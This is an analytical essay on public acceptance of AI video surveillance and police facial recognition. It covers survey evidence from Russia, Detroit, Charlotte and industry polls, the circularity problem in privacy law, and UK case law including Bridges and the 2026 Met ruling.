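People who approve of a surveillance system may be thinking only of its use against criminals. In *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2024) tested whether reminding people of protesters changes their approval. In September 2022 they surveyed 1,000 people online in each of four countries, including the United States, and the next month interviewed 2,462 Russians by phone.

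All participants heard about a fictional state archive that would make it easier to deal with the government. Officials could also combine it with other data, such as CCTV footage, to find and prosecute people who "violate law and order." The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group heard no example of a violation. Another heard that a person who broke a playground bench could be banned from public transport. A third heard that someone who took part in an unauthorized protest could face the same ban. The fourth heard both examples.

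| Country | Approval with no example | Effect of the protest example |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 74.8% | Significant fall |
| Russia | 70.1% | Significant fall, to 45.9% |
| Turkey | 66.7% | Significant fall |
| Germany | 65.9% | Significant fall |
| United States | 45.9% | Fall to about 41%, not significant |

In Russia, hearing about the broken bench barely changed approval, which stayed at 67.3 percent. Approval was 59.6 percent among those who heard both examples, well above the level among those who heard only about the protest. Karpa and Rochlitz suggest that mentioning a crime eases people's fear that the system is meant for repression. If so, a government could make the surveillance of protesters more acceptable by mentioning vandalism as well.

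The American result does not show that Americans are indifferent to the surveillance of protesters. If the four groups were equal in size, about 250 people heard each version, and the margin of error for the difference between two groups was about 9 percentage points. The true effect on support could therefore range from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 4. Americans also disliked the archive even without the protest example, so there were fewer supporters who could change their minds.

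Age groups in the United States also reacted in opposite ways. Americans aged 60 and over were more favorable when the archive could identify protesters, a pattern that Karpa and Rochlitz found in no other country. *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening* reports that 51 percent of this age group approved of the protest version, compared with 33 percent of people aged 18 to 29. Karpa, who wrote it, thinks younger people are more likely to see themselves as possible targets. Each percentage probably comes from only a few dozen people, so the gap could be much smaller or larger than 18 points.

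Political differences were small. Among those who heard the protest example, 43 percent of liberals and 40 percent of conservatives approved. The example significantly reduced approval among liberals, so they may have been more favorable to the archive than conservatives to begin with. Karpa suggests that Democrats may have pictured the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while Republicans pictured Black Lives Matter marches, but the experiment did not include a question about what people had in mind.

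That political balance may not have lasted. Karpa cites separate polling on whether people support someone who protests against the opposing party without a permit. In late 2022, about 30 percent of both Democrats and Republicans did. By late 2025, more than 40 percent of Democrats did, but fewer than 20 percent of Republicans. If Karpa and Rochlitz repeated their experiment now, Democrats and Republicans might well disagree about a system that identifies protesters. The experiment also concerned a whole archive of personal data, so it cannot show how people would react to a camera on its own.

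### Cameras and race in Detroit and Charlotte

In Detroit, the largest city in the United States with a Black majority, businesses such as gas stations and liquor stores can join a police program called Project Green Light. They install a flashing green light and buy cameras that send live video to the police, and in return the police prioritize their calls. The video also feeds into the police facial recognition system. By 2024 the program had more than 900 sites, and facial recognition had led police to arrest three innocent Black people.

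Lu, Moy and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Policing Surveillance Technologies in Detroit*, analyzed 1,908 residents' answers to a survey from the summer of 2022. Residents said whether more Green Light cameras in their neighborhood would make them feel less safe (1), no different (2) or safer (3). Black residents averaged 2.56 and others 2.44, a small but statistically significant difference. Both groups leaned toward feeling safer.

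Residents were less enthusiastic about facial recognition than about cameras. Their average comfort with its use in police investigations was 2.50, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 4, and Black residents did not differ significantly from others. Among Black women, those aged 60 and over felt safest with more cameras, but those under 40 were the most comfortable with facial recognition. A resident who welcomes a camera outside a gas station may therefore not want software to compare her face with a police database.

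Detroit residents were much better informed than those in Leon County, Florida, most of whom were wrong or unsure about what their police used. In Detroit, about 91 percent had heard of Project Green Light and 64 percent knew that the police used facial recognition, so ignorance doesn't easily explain their support for the cameras.

Lu and colleagues nevertheless argue that the survey should not count as public approval. They also held interviews, focus groups and workshops with 22 Black residents of the city's Eastside. The residents' average age was 61, and most had household incomes below $30,000. They doubted that a camera would stop anyone with a gun, but hoped it might help catch the person afterwards. Several knew that facial recognition had misidentified Black people, and some expected it to improve. One said of the cameras, "I'd rather have them than not have them." The president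 of a block club wanted the city to pay for a dog park, a place for children to play basketball and a community garden.

Lu and colleagues call this attitude "better than nothing," which fairly describes what residents told them. The survey could not reveal it because it never offered a choice between cameras and other spending. But these residents still prefer cameras to nothing, and by their own account they would be worse off if the city removed the cameras without replacing them with something else. The small group also can't represent Detroit as a whole, and the lead researcher has worked with local campaigns against surveillance, as disclosed in the paper.

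A person can feel safer near a camera and still object to how the city's surveillance treats Black people as a group. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) quotes Tawana Petty, who told Detroit's city council in 2020 that police were using biased facial recognition on Black residents while the technology was "being banned in predominately white cities." Her complaint was about unequal treatment between cities, which a question about feeling safe does not measure.

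In Charlotte, North Carolina, Black residents seemed less reassured by cameras than white residents. Ardabili and colleagues surveyed 410 people in August and September 2023, approaching every fifth person at farmers' markets and at church and library events. Black respondents were less likely than white ones to agree that video surveillance made them feel safer, with an odds ratio of about 0.72, and were more concerned about understanding how such systems work.

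The paper's published results don't establish its summary's more favorable claim that older Black people support AI surveillance despite worries about data, because they estimate the effects of age and race separately and include no estimate for older Black people in particular. The researchers also compared answers to 42 questions across seven characteristics, for a total of 294 comparisons. About 15 of those would look statistically significant by chance even if no real differences existed.

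The answers reported by Ardabili and colleagues are poor evidence that Black residents tolerate errors, because some people probably misread the questions. Black and Asian respondents were more willing than white ones to trust a system in which half of all alarms are false, and Ardabili and colleagues conclude that the people most likely to be misidentified are the most tolerant of misidentification. But Black respondents were less willing than white ones to trust a system in which only 10 percent of alarms are false. Nobody who understood both questions should trust the worse system and reject the better one.

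The results from Detroit and Charlotte can both be correct. Detroit residents were judging a familiar program that promises faster police responses to local businesses, while people in Charlotte were judging surveillance in general. The groups being compared also differed. Non-Black people in Detroit live in the same high-crime city as their Black neighbors, but white visitors to a Charlotte farmers' market may come from much safer neighborhoods than the Black people at a church event.

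### Wanting protection and fearing the police

Florida State University researchers describe a long-running dispute. Critics say surveillance falls hardest on poor neighborhoods and communities of color. Police reply that crime is often highest in those places, and that residents make many of the requests for more cameras. Both claims can be true, because people there are more exposed to crime and to policing.

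People in a district with more crime and more mistaken police stops could have more reason both to want cameras and to fear them. As an invented example, suppose that 10 in 100 residents of one district are robbed or burgled each year and police stop 1 in 100 by mistake, while both risks are a tenth as high in a safer district. If cameras cut crime by a tenth but doubled mistaken stops, the first district would have one fewer victim and one more mistaken stop for every 100 residents. The safer district would have one fewer victim and one more mistaken stop for every 1,000, so both the benefit and the harm would be a tenth as large there.

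One Detroit interviewee had experienced break-ins, gunfire into his home and a near robbery at a cash machine. He said that people in wealthier areas did not have to worry about security as he did. His experience helps explain why he might want cameras, but the argument that exposure to both crime and policing shapes people's views is plausible but largely untested. Neither the Detroit nor the Charlotte survey analysis compared crime victims with other people, or people whom police had stopped with those they had not.

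Similar reasoning may explain why women often view cameras more favorably than men do. In Charlotte, women were more likely than men to say that cameras made them feel safer and less likely to see them as a threat to privacy. Women's odds of naming sexual harassment among their top three safety concerns were 4.6 times men's. In Detroit, Black women felt slightly safer with the cameras than Black men did. But *AI Eyes on the Road* found no significant effect of gender on acceptance of traffic cameras, which offer little protection against harassment.

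Views differ less consistently by age. Older people in Charlotte saw more benefit in an AI system after watching a 30-second video of it. Research that Karpa and Rochlitz review suggests that older people are more tolerant of surveillance by the state and younger people of surveillance by companies. In the traffic study, however, age made no significant difference to acceptance.

### Culture, familiarity, trust and fear

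Researchers often attribute China's higher acceptance to culture, arguing that people in collectivist societies see surveillance as serving a common good, while people in individualist ones put their own privacy first. But if culture produced a general attitude to being watched, Chinese participants should also have been more accepting of ordinary traffic cameras, and they were not. Karpa and Rochlitz found differences just as large between Western democracies. Approval of the state archive was 29 percentage points higher among Estonians than among Americans. National history may account for some of these differences. Steinacker and colleagues point to Germany's two surveillance dictatorships, and Karpa and Rochlitz to the American emphasis on freedom, but neither explanation has been tested.

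Familiarity fits the traffic results better. Drivers everywhere have lived with ordinary cameras for decades, but AI is a bigger part of daily life in China than elsewhere, from payments to policing. Among the effects people expected from facial recognition in the 2019 survey, China differed most from the other countries on convenience, which people learn about by using a technology. But familiarity does not always lead to acceptance. Detroit residents knew a good deal about police facial recognition and were still evenly divided on it, perhaps because what they knew included wrongful arrests.

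There is also good evidence that trust in government helps explain people's views, at least within countries. In Karpa and Rochlitz's surveys, people who approved of the direction their country was taking tended to be more favorable to the archive. People who were satisfied with their public services also wanted it more, although Karpa and Rochlitz had expected more support from people with poor services, as a way around bad officials. Trust is less useful for predicting which countries are more accepting of surveillance. In 2019 more than twice as many Germans as Britons trusted their government "a lot," yet slightly fewer Germans accepted facial recognition in public.

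Some people in authoritarian countries may also be afraid to say what they think. When Steinacker and colleagues asked whether the government had used surveillance against its own citizens in a negative way, half of the Chinese respondents said they did not know, compared with about a third of Germans and Americans. Some may not have known, but "don't know" is also a safe answer. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) found experimentally that people in Kazakhstan who feel watched hold back from political expression. This makes it harder to interpret the 78.1 percent approval of government by algorithm that Karpa and Rochlitz recorded in a separate survey there in March 2025.

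However, fear is unlikely to explain all of these results. If the Chinese participants had answered out of fear, they should also have rated ordinary state cameras higher than Americans did, but they did not. Russian support for the archive fell when protesters were mentioned, which fear is unlikely to have caused because approval was then the safest answer. If some Russians did hide their views, actual support probably fell by more than 24 points.

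Researchers can partly get around people's fear of answering honestly with a list experiment. They show one group several harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, then ask people only how many they agree with. The difference between the groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any one person's answer. Political scientists have used this method to measure support for Vladimir Putin, but none of the camera surveys described here used it.

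People can also give an honest answer based on one-sided information. Russians who got their news mainly from state-controlled media supported the archive more than those who relied on online sources, whichever version they heard. Karpa and Rochlitz also cite an experiment in China, where approval of the government's social credit systems, which reward and punish citizens for their conduct, fell significantly once people learned that officials could use them for repression.

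## How much should public acceptance count?

People's answers to questions about cameras depend on what the questions mention, as do Russians' answers about a state archive. Companies that sell cameras ask some of the questions about them.

### What two camera companies asked

LiveView Technologies (LVT), a Utah company that sells camera towers to stores and cities, paid the Harris Poll to survey 2,089 American adults in March 2026 and published the main results in *Americans Have Safety Concerns and a Surveillance Opinion* (2026). The polling firm YouGov then surveyed 1,003 US citizens for *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026). In July, the camera maker Axis surveyed more than 1,000 adults, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Public Comfort With Video Surveillance Grows, But Privacy Expectations Remain High*.

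| Poll | What people judged | Benefit mentioned | Cost mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVT | Businesses matching faces against "known violent offenders" | Spotting violent people | None | 79% acceptable |
| LVT | AI cameras detecting suspicious behaviors "before they occur" | Preventing crime | None | 60% in favor |
| LVT | Facial recognition monitoring them at a protest, town hall or rally | None | Political monitoring | 63% concerned |
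| Axis | Their comfort with video surveillance compared with five years ago | None | None | 58% more comfortable, 11% less |
| YouGov | The government monitoring faces in public | Criminal investigation, in one answer option | Being monitored | 9% always acceptable, 52% only for people under investigation, 26% never |
| YouGov | A ban on police facial recognition | None | None | 43% in favor, 35% against |

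LVT's question about violent offenders is worded as if the list were accurate, and it doesn't mention mistaken matches. A store's real list might also include shoplifters or people staff added by mistake. The question about AI cameras is likewise worded as if the cameras work.

Even so, the 79 percent is plausible. Organizations that don't sell cameras have found similar support when they asked about a narrow and serious purpose. In a survey by the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, 78 percent were comfortable with using facial recognition to find missing people and 77 percent with using it to identify suspects after an incident. But such figures don't show support for facial recognition in general. When YouGov asked about banning police use of it, without naming a purpose, more people supported the ban than opposed it.

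Opinion on license-plate readers shows a similar gap. In LVT's poll, 78 percent said they felt safer parking in lots that had them. But the National Policing Institute's *Purpose and governance drive public opinion about the use of ALPR* reports that 54.4 percent of its respondents opposed police use of the readers in their community and 34.6 percent supported it. The two questions differ in who runs the readers and in whether they concern a feeling or a policy, so a driver could feel safer parking near a reader and still not want the police to have her records.

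A survey's sponsor also chooses its topics. LVT asked whether cities and businesses should be able to switch individual AI features on and off, and 74 percent agreed. TechBuzz News (2026), which covers Utah's technology companies, pointed out that LVT promotes this flexibility in its own products. The company did publish some less favorable results, including that 63 percent were worried about monitoring at political events. But it also tells customers, in *Survey Shows Strong Support for Security Cameras and ALPR in Public Spaces*, that its findings may help with "defending a security investment."

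Some of the distortion comes when other people repeat the results. LVT asked whether highly visible cameras would make people feel safer at night in a place they would otherwise avoid, and 84 percent said yes. In August TechBuzz News shortened this to 84 percent saying that such cameras "help them feel safe." It also presented the 45 percent of citizens who had avoided some political activity as evidence of unease about tracking, but LVT had asked whether people avoided activities because they felt unsafe or feared confrontation, which need not involve cameras.

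Axis asked people to recall how their comfort with cameras had changed, so someone who went from hating cameras to disliking them counts as more comfortable. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *Research finds increased public acceptance of video surveillance*, the 58 percent includes 15 percent who were only "slightly" more comfortable, and another 31 percent were neutral or unsure. A better method is to ask the same question in different years. The polling company CivicScience found that the share of Americans "very" concerned about consumer privacy rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 51 percent in 2026. Consumer privacy is a much broader subject than cameras, so both results could be right.

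Governments also have an interest in survey results. Britain's Home Office, which supports police use of facial recognition, commissioned a survey in January 2025. *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* reports the main findings but not the answers to every question, so readers see only what the department chose to publish first.

### Answers without settled opinions

YouGov's results suggest that many people have no firm view. Only 26 percent said it was never acceptable for the government to monitor faces in public, yet 43 percent wanted to ban police from using facial recognition. At least 17 percent therefore supported a ban but did not say that such monitoring was never acceptable. Some of them may accept the technology in principle but not trust the police with it. Others may have answered each question on the spot, without a settled opinion.

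The most popular answer was that monitoring is acceptable only for people under investigation. That answer is also hard to apply to live facial recognition, which scans everyone to find a few people, so someone who gave it could support or oppose the technology.

In the Axis poll, 70 percent said they were very or extremely aware of surveillance systems in public places. They may have meant only that they notice cameras. As the Leon County survey showed, people often do not know whether their police use facial recognition.

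People's behavior doesn't settle the question either. Only 18 percent of people in the Axis poll said they had avoided a place because of surveillance, though 32 percent of Generation Z and 6 percent of baby boomers said so. Many of those who hadn't may have had no alternative, such as a nearby station without cameras.

### Intrusive but worth it

Someone who supports a camera may think it barely affects her privacy, or may dislike it but consider it worth the loss of privacy. Most polls count both as support. Slobogin (2002), in *Public Privacy*, tried to measure that loss separately from support. He asked 190 people called for jury duty in Gainesville, Florida, to rate police methods from 1 (not intrusive) to 100 (very intrusive). He asked them to assume that the police were looking for evidence of crime but that the person affected was innocent.

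| Police method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Searching foliage in a public park | 8 |
| Cameras at national monuments | 20 |
| Stopping drivers at a roadblock for 15 seconds | 35 |
| Hidden street cameras | 42 |
| An officer noticeably following someone down the street | 50 |
| Visible street cameras, tapes destroyed after 96 hours | 53 |
| Patting down someone's clothing for weapons | 68 |
| Searching a bedroom | 76 |

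People found visible street cameras about as intrusive as being followed by an officer. The intrusiveness rating rose to between 70 and 75 when the police could keep the tapes indefinitely and release them to government agencies and the media. Storage time made little difference in the later vignette studies, but those studies did not combine it with this kind of wider release.

The cameras in the survey could zoom but not recognize faces, and residents of one Florida city in 2002 cannot represent people elsewhere today. The ranking is more useful than the scores, since a rating of 53 has no fixed meaning. Slobogin used the ranking to argue that street cameras deserve at least as much legal control as roadblocks. He also cites Jason Ditton's finding that positively framed questions raised acceptance of British street cameras by 20 percentage points. Earlier professional surveys had found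 69 percent support, but Ditton concluded that supporters would be a large minority without favorable framing. His conclusion assumes that the framing effect in his study also applied to those earlier surveys.

### What people predict and what they think they are owed

YouGov's results show that what people think the government is doing can differ widely from what they think is right. Fifty-seven percent thought the government was already monitoring citizens' faces in public, and 32 percent thought it was monitoring their own, but only 9 percent found such monitoring always acceptable.

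In *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) asked people separately what they predict and what they think the law allows. Participants imagined an arrest, then said whether the person arrested would reasonably expect the police to carry out various searches and whether the Constitution allowed those searches without a warrant. Some heard that the arrest was for possessing cocaine, and others that it was for attempted murder. The crime affected their answers about expectations but not about warrants. Kugler and Strahilevitz suggest that some people took the question about expectations to be about what the police would bother to do.

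### Do more cameras lower expectations?

If officials decide what is acceptable by asking what people expect, they may be able to change the answer by installing cameras. Suppose 55 percent of residents object to face matching on streets, but only 40 percent object in stations. The city installs it in stations. Two years later people are used to it, and objections to face matching on streets have fallen to 45 percent. The city can now claim majority support for using it on streets, which most residents had opposed.

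Lawyers call this the circularity problem. It matters in the United States because constitutional protection against police searches depends partly on which expectations of privacy society considers reasonable. In 1979 the Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People would then stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said that such "conditioned" expectations could not decide how much protection people had.

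Kugler and Strahilevitz tested whether a change in the law alters what people expect. In June 2014 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled, in *Riley v. California*, that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed 700 people two weeks before the ruling, and new samples one week, one year and two years after it. On their scale from 1 to 5, higher scores mean a stronger expectation of privacy.

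| | Two weeks before | One week after | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of a phone during arrest | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
| Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant | 66% | 72% | 66% | 65% |
| Facial recognition at the Super Bowl | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Police camera in a park | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.41 | 2.48 |

The ruling had a small effect on expectations about phones, but only among the 40 percent who said they had heard of it, and the effect had disappeared a year later. The ruling had been front-page news, so this is good evidence that court decisions do not quickly change public expectations.

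The researchers also told participants about the ruling at the end of each later survey and then repeated the questions. Among those who had not heard of it, the phone score rose from 2.83 to 3.67. Kugler and Strahilevitz think many were echoing what they had just been told. A city that tells residents facial recognition is legal before asking about it could likewise get a more favorable answer without changing what they believe in daily life.

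The study tests the argument less well for cameras. *Riley* increased privacy, while new cameras reduce it, and people read about the ruling once but may walk past a camera every day. Kugler and Strahilevitz accept that expectations might slowly follow a change in police practice, but they doubt that this matters much, because most people never see the police carry out a search. That reason is weaker for cameras, which people can see on lampposts.

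Objections to facial recognition software checking Super Bowl fans for "known terrorists" fell significantly over the two years. This also fits slow habituation, but privacy expectations about police activating a laptop's webcam fell too, and hardly anyone sees that happen often enough to get used to it. Worry about terrorism or some other general change in mood could explain both declines. Expectations about cameras in parks, which people do encounter, did not change significantly.

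Older evidence suggests that some objections last. Americans still rated police searches of bank records as highly intrusive long after courts had approved them. In Pittsburgh, people became less surprised by camera uses over ten days but more likely to refuse them, so getting used to a practice does not always mean accepting it. A proper test would follow the same residents for years as their city added face-matching cameras, and nobody has done this.

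Donelson argues in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity* that the worry was always broader than court rulings. In his view, it is wrong to deny people protection because their expectations of privacy were improperly lowered, whether by judges or by something else, such as years of unlawful government monitoring. If he is right, the findings about *Riley* leave most of the problem unresolved.

Asking people what they think they are owed, rather than what they predict, reduces the risk of circularity but does not remove it, because people's sense of what they are owed can also change. Kugler and Strahilevitz see nothing wrong with views adapting to new technology over a generation. Their position is reasonable if people have come to value the benefits, but not if they have only learned that objecting makes no difference. A survey can help distinguish these cases by asking whether residents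 would remove the cameras if they could.

### A popular system with unequal errors

Suppose a city has 200,000 residents, of whom 20,000 belong to an ethnic minority. Its live facial recognition leads to 200 arrests of wanted people and 100 mistaken stops a year. Eighty of the people stopped by mistake belong to the minority. A minority resident's yearly risk of being stopped by mistake is therefore 1 in 250, which is 36 times the risk of 1 in 9,000 for everyone else.

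Eighty percent of the majority approve of the system, as do 30 percent of the minority, so overall approval is 75 percent. If every member of the minority opposed it, approval would still be 72 percent.

This approval can be seen as democratic permission, since residents pay for the cameras and live with the crime, and so have a better claim to decide than a judge or a consultant. The legal scholar William Stuntz, whom Slobogin discusses, saw a version of this reasoning in a Supreme Court decision on roadblocks: when a police tactic affects a large group, its members can vote out the officials responsible, but a lone suspect cannot. The argument is persuasive when everyone bears roughly the same burden. In this city, most voters face little risk of a mistaken stop, and most of the risk falls on a tenth of the population. A poll gives even weaker permission than an election, because nobody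 campaigns before it or has to answer for the result.

People may also accept surveillance of others more readily than surveillance of themselves. YouGov asked whether it was acceptable for the government to monitor the online activity of various groups. Twenty-four percent said yes for US citizens, 36 percent for Muslims and 56 percent for illegal immigrants. Beliefs about who is dangerous may explain some of the difference, but it is still a reason not to treat one group's approval as another's consent.

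Acceptance can instead serve as evidence of social norms. The legal scholar Robert Post argues that when privacy means dignity, it can be measured only by the norms people actually hold. Judges and officials may badly misjudge those norms, and Slobogin's survey suggests that the Supreme Court has done so. In the invented city, a survey could show that most residents see a face scan as a minor intrusion. It would be less informative about being stopped and questioned by mistake, and an average would mostly reflect the views of the people least likely to be stopped.

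Kugler and Strahilevitz would base privacy protection on the median citizen's views. They point out that under this rule, a government could not lower everyone's protection by concentrating surveillance on a powerless group. But the median citizen here belongs to the majority, so the rule would give little weight to the minority's objections.

A system passes a proportionality test if it serves an important aim, it works, nothing less harmful would do nearly as well, and its benefit justifies the remaining harm. Public acceptance is one input to this test. It can show how much residents value the arrests and how intrusive they find the scans, but not whether the harm is necessary. Suppose a higher match threshold would reduce mistaken stops from 100 to 20 and arrests from 200 to 180. To keep the present threshold, the city would have to justify 80 extra mistaken stops by 20 extra arrests.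 That would be very hard if the extra arrests were for missed court dates, and less clearly so if they were for rape. The 75 percent approval of the present system doesn't help with this choice, because nobody asked residents about the alternative.

Critics of proportionality reply that a city can make almost anything look balanced by giving the majority's safety enough weight. They hold that majority acceptance is irrelevant when a minority's rights are at stake. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*, a 1943 case on compulsory flag salutes in schools, the Supreme Court said that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote." Popular support for facial recognition would not make a mistaken arrest any fairer. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* recounts how police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid, a Black man, for stealing purses in Louisiana, a state he had never visited,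 after the software wrongly matched him to the thief.

This view explains why some majorities should not count. In YouGov's *Law Enforcement*, 26 percent of Americans found it acceptable for police to use racial profiling when choosing whom to include in facial recognition databases, and 56 percent did not. The profiling would be just as unfair if the two figures were reversed.

But someone still has to say which right the system violates. Nearly every policy affects some groups more than others, and a right never to be stopped by mistake would rule out ordinary policing too. A more plausible right would forbid the city to impose a much higher risk of wrongful stops on one ethnic group when it could avoid doing so. The city would then have to raise the threshold, change where it scans or correct its watchlist, and switch the system off if those measures failed. The minority's opinions matter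 when choosing between remedies, since its members may also want protection from crime, as many Black residents of Detroit did. Still, the 30 percent in the invented city who approve cannot waive the rights of the other 70 percent.

The rights argument is the strongest of the four about errors, and it limits what a majority may choose. Within those limits, proportionality is a better way to settle the remaining trade-offs than counting supporters, and evidence of norms helps officials judge how heavy the burden is. Democratic permission matters most in deciding who may authorize the system at all. A police force that installs cameras without asking elected officials has made a decision that belongs to the public, even if the cameras are lawful and accurate.

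### What a city can learn from a survey

A city can use a survey to learn which uses of surveillance residents object to, and so which ones need a stronger justification. In the National Policing Institute's survey, acceptance of license-plate readers ranged from 88.3 percent for finding missing or abducted children to 17.7 percent for the least popular purpose. A council with those results would have good reason to authorize the readers only for specific purposes.

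A survey can also show which opinions rest on mistaken beliefs. In the ICO's survey, people who thought facial recognition was accurate were more likely to be comfortable with it. If residents think the local system makes no mistakes, the city should publish the error rate and ask again. It should tell respondents who runs the cameras, who is on the watchlist, how many people police stop by mistake and what else the money could buy. Describing the benefits first to half the sample and the drawbacks first to the other half would show how much the order affects the answers.

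The city has to survey enough members of a minority to learn what they think. A random sample of 1,000 people in the invented city would include about 100 from the minority, so the group's 30 percent approval rate would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Surveying 400 members of the minority would halve that margin. The city could also ask the same questions before and after installing the cameras, and in a neighborhood without them, to see whether the cameras changed people's opinions.

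The city can ask residents how many mistaken stops they would tolerate for each arrest, and it has to include the people most likely to be stopped. It also has to count the stops, because a survey can't show how often the software is wrong. Nor can a survey show whether the software reduces crime.

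## What do courts and legislatures allow?

The first legal question about AI video surveillance differs by jurisdiction. In England, judges ask whether published rules limit what officers may do with the cameras. In the European Union, police have to ask whether their purpose falls within a short list of exceptions to a ban. In the United States, judges ask whether the police have carried out a "search" at all. In mainland China, the main issue is whether a camera serves public security.

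### Why British police lost in 2020

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and Articles 10 and 11 protect free expression and peaceful assembly. A government that interferes with these rights must show that the interference has a proper basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. British judges decide whether it is necessary using a proportionality test much like the one described earlier.

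No British statute deals specifically with live facial recognition. The police rely on their common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, as they do for ordinary CCTV, but they need an act of Parliament to use physically intrusive methods such as taking fingerprints.

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff. The police won the initial case in 2019, but the judges held that extracting identifying measurements from someone's face interferes with her private life, even when the software deletes them almost at once. They held that photographing her in the street does not. English law therefore rejects Posner's view that a machine cannot invade privacy.

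The Court of Appeal reversed the result in 2020 because the rules had two large gaps. The force could put people on a watchlist if it wanted intelligence about them, which could cover almost anyone who interested an officer. None of its documents set criteria for where the cameras could go. The judges also faulted the force's data protection assessment and its failure to check properly whether the software was biased by race or sex.

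Bridges lost on proportionality, however. The judges thought the effect on a passer-by who was not on the watchlist was negligible, and that it did not count for more just because thousands of others experienced the same thing. So the police had lost mainly because their rules were inadequate, a problem that police forces could fix by writing better ones.

### The Metropolitan Police's rules

The Met adopted its current policy in September 2024. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) describes when the policy allows live facial recognition.

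| Situation | Where and when | Whom the police may look for |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | A small area in the top quarter locally for crime or for rising crime, or an access route within about 300 meters | Suspects in the kinds of offense common there, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, people under certain court orders |
| Missing-person hotspot | A small area where missing people are likely to be | Everyone the Met lists as missing |
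| Protective security | Critical infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence suggests a threat, including nearby transport stops | People with terrorism convictions, suspects in dangerous or serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, and several other groups |
| Specific intelligence | A place where a particular person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people, some victims of serious crime |

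The rule on transport stops matters for protests because officers can scan people on their way to a march, as they did at King's Cross in May 2026.

The policy sets no fixed hours or maximum number of sessions. An officer has to apply in writing for each session, and a more senior officer has to refuse if it would be disproportionate or a less intrusive method would work. The commander on the ground can stop a session at any time. The police make all of these decisions themselves, though they normally have to announce each session in advance and put up signs.

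Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy in the High Court. The software had mistaken Thompson for his brother. They accepted that the police could use the technology but argued that officers could still use it in almost any busy place. Their expert, the mathematician Martin Utley, estimated that the hotspot rules allowed cameras in 85 percent of the Metropolitan Police's area. He reduced this to 62 percent after the force objected that much of London isn't public space.

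The policy's geometry helps explain those figures, which may seem odd for a rule about the top quarter. The force divides London into hexagons with 200-meter sides. A hexagon can qualify as a hotspot through either its crime rate or the rise in that rate, so up to half of them could qualify. Each hexagon covers about 0.10 square kilometers, and a 300-meter margin on every side brings that to about 0.75, seven times as much. Neighboring margins overlap and cameras in the margin must be on access routes, so the share of London where cameras are permitted grows less than sevenfold, but it can still be far more than a quarter.

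### Why the Met won on April 21, 2026

The two judges dismissed the claim. They reasoned that the law forbids arbitrary power, meaning decisions that depend on an official's whim or malice, and that a broad power is not necessarily arbitrary. They therefore saw no use in knowing whether a rule covers 85 percent of London or 62 percent, and they refused to admit Utley's reports.

In *Gillan v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights had already found that a counterterrorism law gave officers arbitrary power by letting them stop and search people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. By contrast, the Met's officers have to fit each session into one of the permitted situations, choose the watchlist by set categories and justify the location. The claimants objected that officers could identify a hotspot from "operational experience" as well as crime data. Holgate and Farbey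 answered that the phrase meant the force's collective knowledge, which still had to show that crime was in the top quarter or rising unusually fast.

The claimants also argued that people on a watchlist need not have any connection to the place where the police scan. A man who commits burglaries in southwest London could be on the list for a session in the northeast. The Met conceded that this was true of some groups, including suspects in serious crimes and people wanted by the courts. The judges replied that extra names make no difference to innocent passers-by, as long as the police could find someone on the list.

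That is right about the scan, but a longer list also produces more false matches, as the laboratory results quoted in the judgment show. The Met now uses a higher threshold than in those tests, which makes errors much rarer, but the length of the list still matters.

Both sides agreed that the speech and assembly claims, under Articles 10 and 11, raised the same legal issue as the Article 8 claim, so they failed too. Officers have to consider whether the cameras would deter people from a lawful protest, and the judges counted this as an effective safeguard. But nobody has measured how many people a scan keeps away, so officers have little evidence to base that judgment on.

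### What the ruling left open

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the Met's scanning was unnecessary or disproportionate, so the judges decided neither point. Had the two argued that it was disproportionate, the court would have faced a difference between the policy and *Bridges*. Under the policy, scanning is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, but in *Bridges* the Court of Appeal held that the number of people affected did not give the intrusion more weight.

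The question of discrimination also remains open. The claimants suggested that the police might scan ethnic minority areas more than others, but the judges found the argument too thin to decide. Inforrm, a legal blog, called this a missed opportunity. The judges accepted that the force may have used one watchlist at different locations, since some lists were identical in size, but they held that this concerned how officers applied the policy. They also declined to consider fixed cameras like those in Croydon or a link between facial recognition and the wider CCTV network, which they thought speculative. The Met has since planned many more fixed cameras, so a later court may have to rule on them.

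The judgment doesn't show that the 2024 stop was justified either, because Thompson's original claim concerned an earlier policy and he withdrew it after the Met agreed to pay him a settlement. Big Brother Watch credits the lawsuit with prompting the stricter rules, although the Met had decided to review its policy two months before he sued. Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. No appeal ruling is known as of early December 2026.

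### Britain's promised law

On November 4, 2026, the government promised a law specifically on facial recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a new watchdog, compulsory independent testing for bias, and a legal code of practice for police, with a separate one for businesses. In extreme cases, the watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology.

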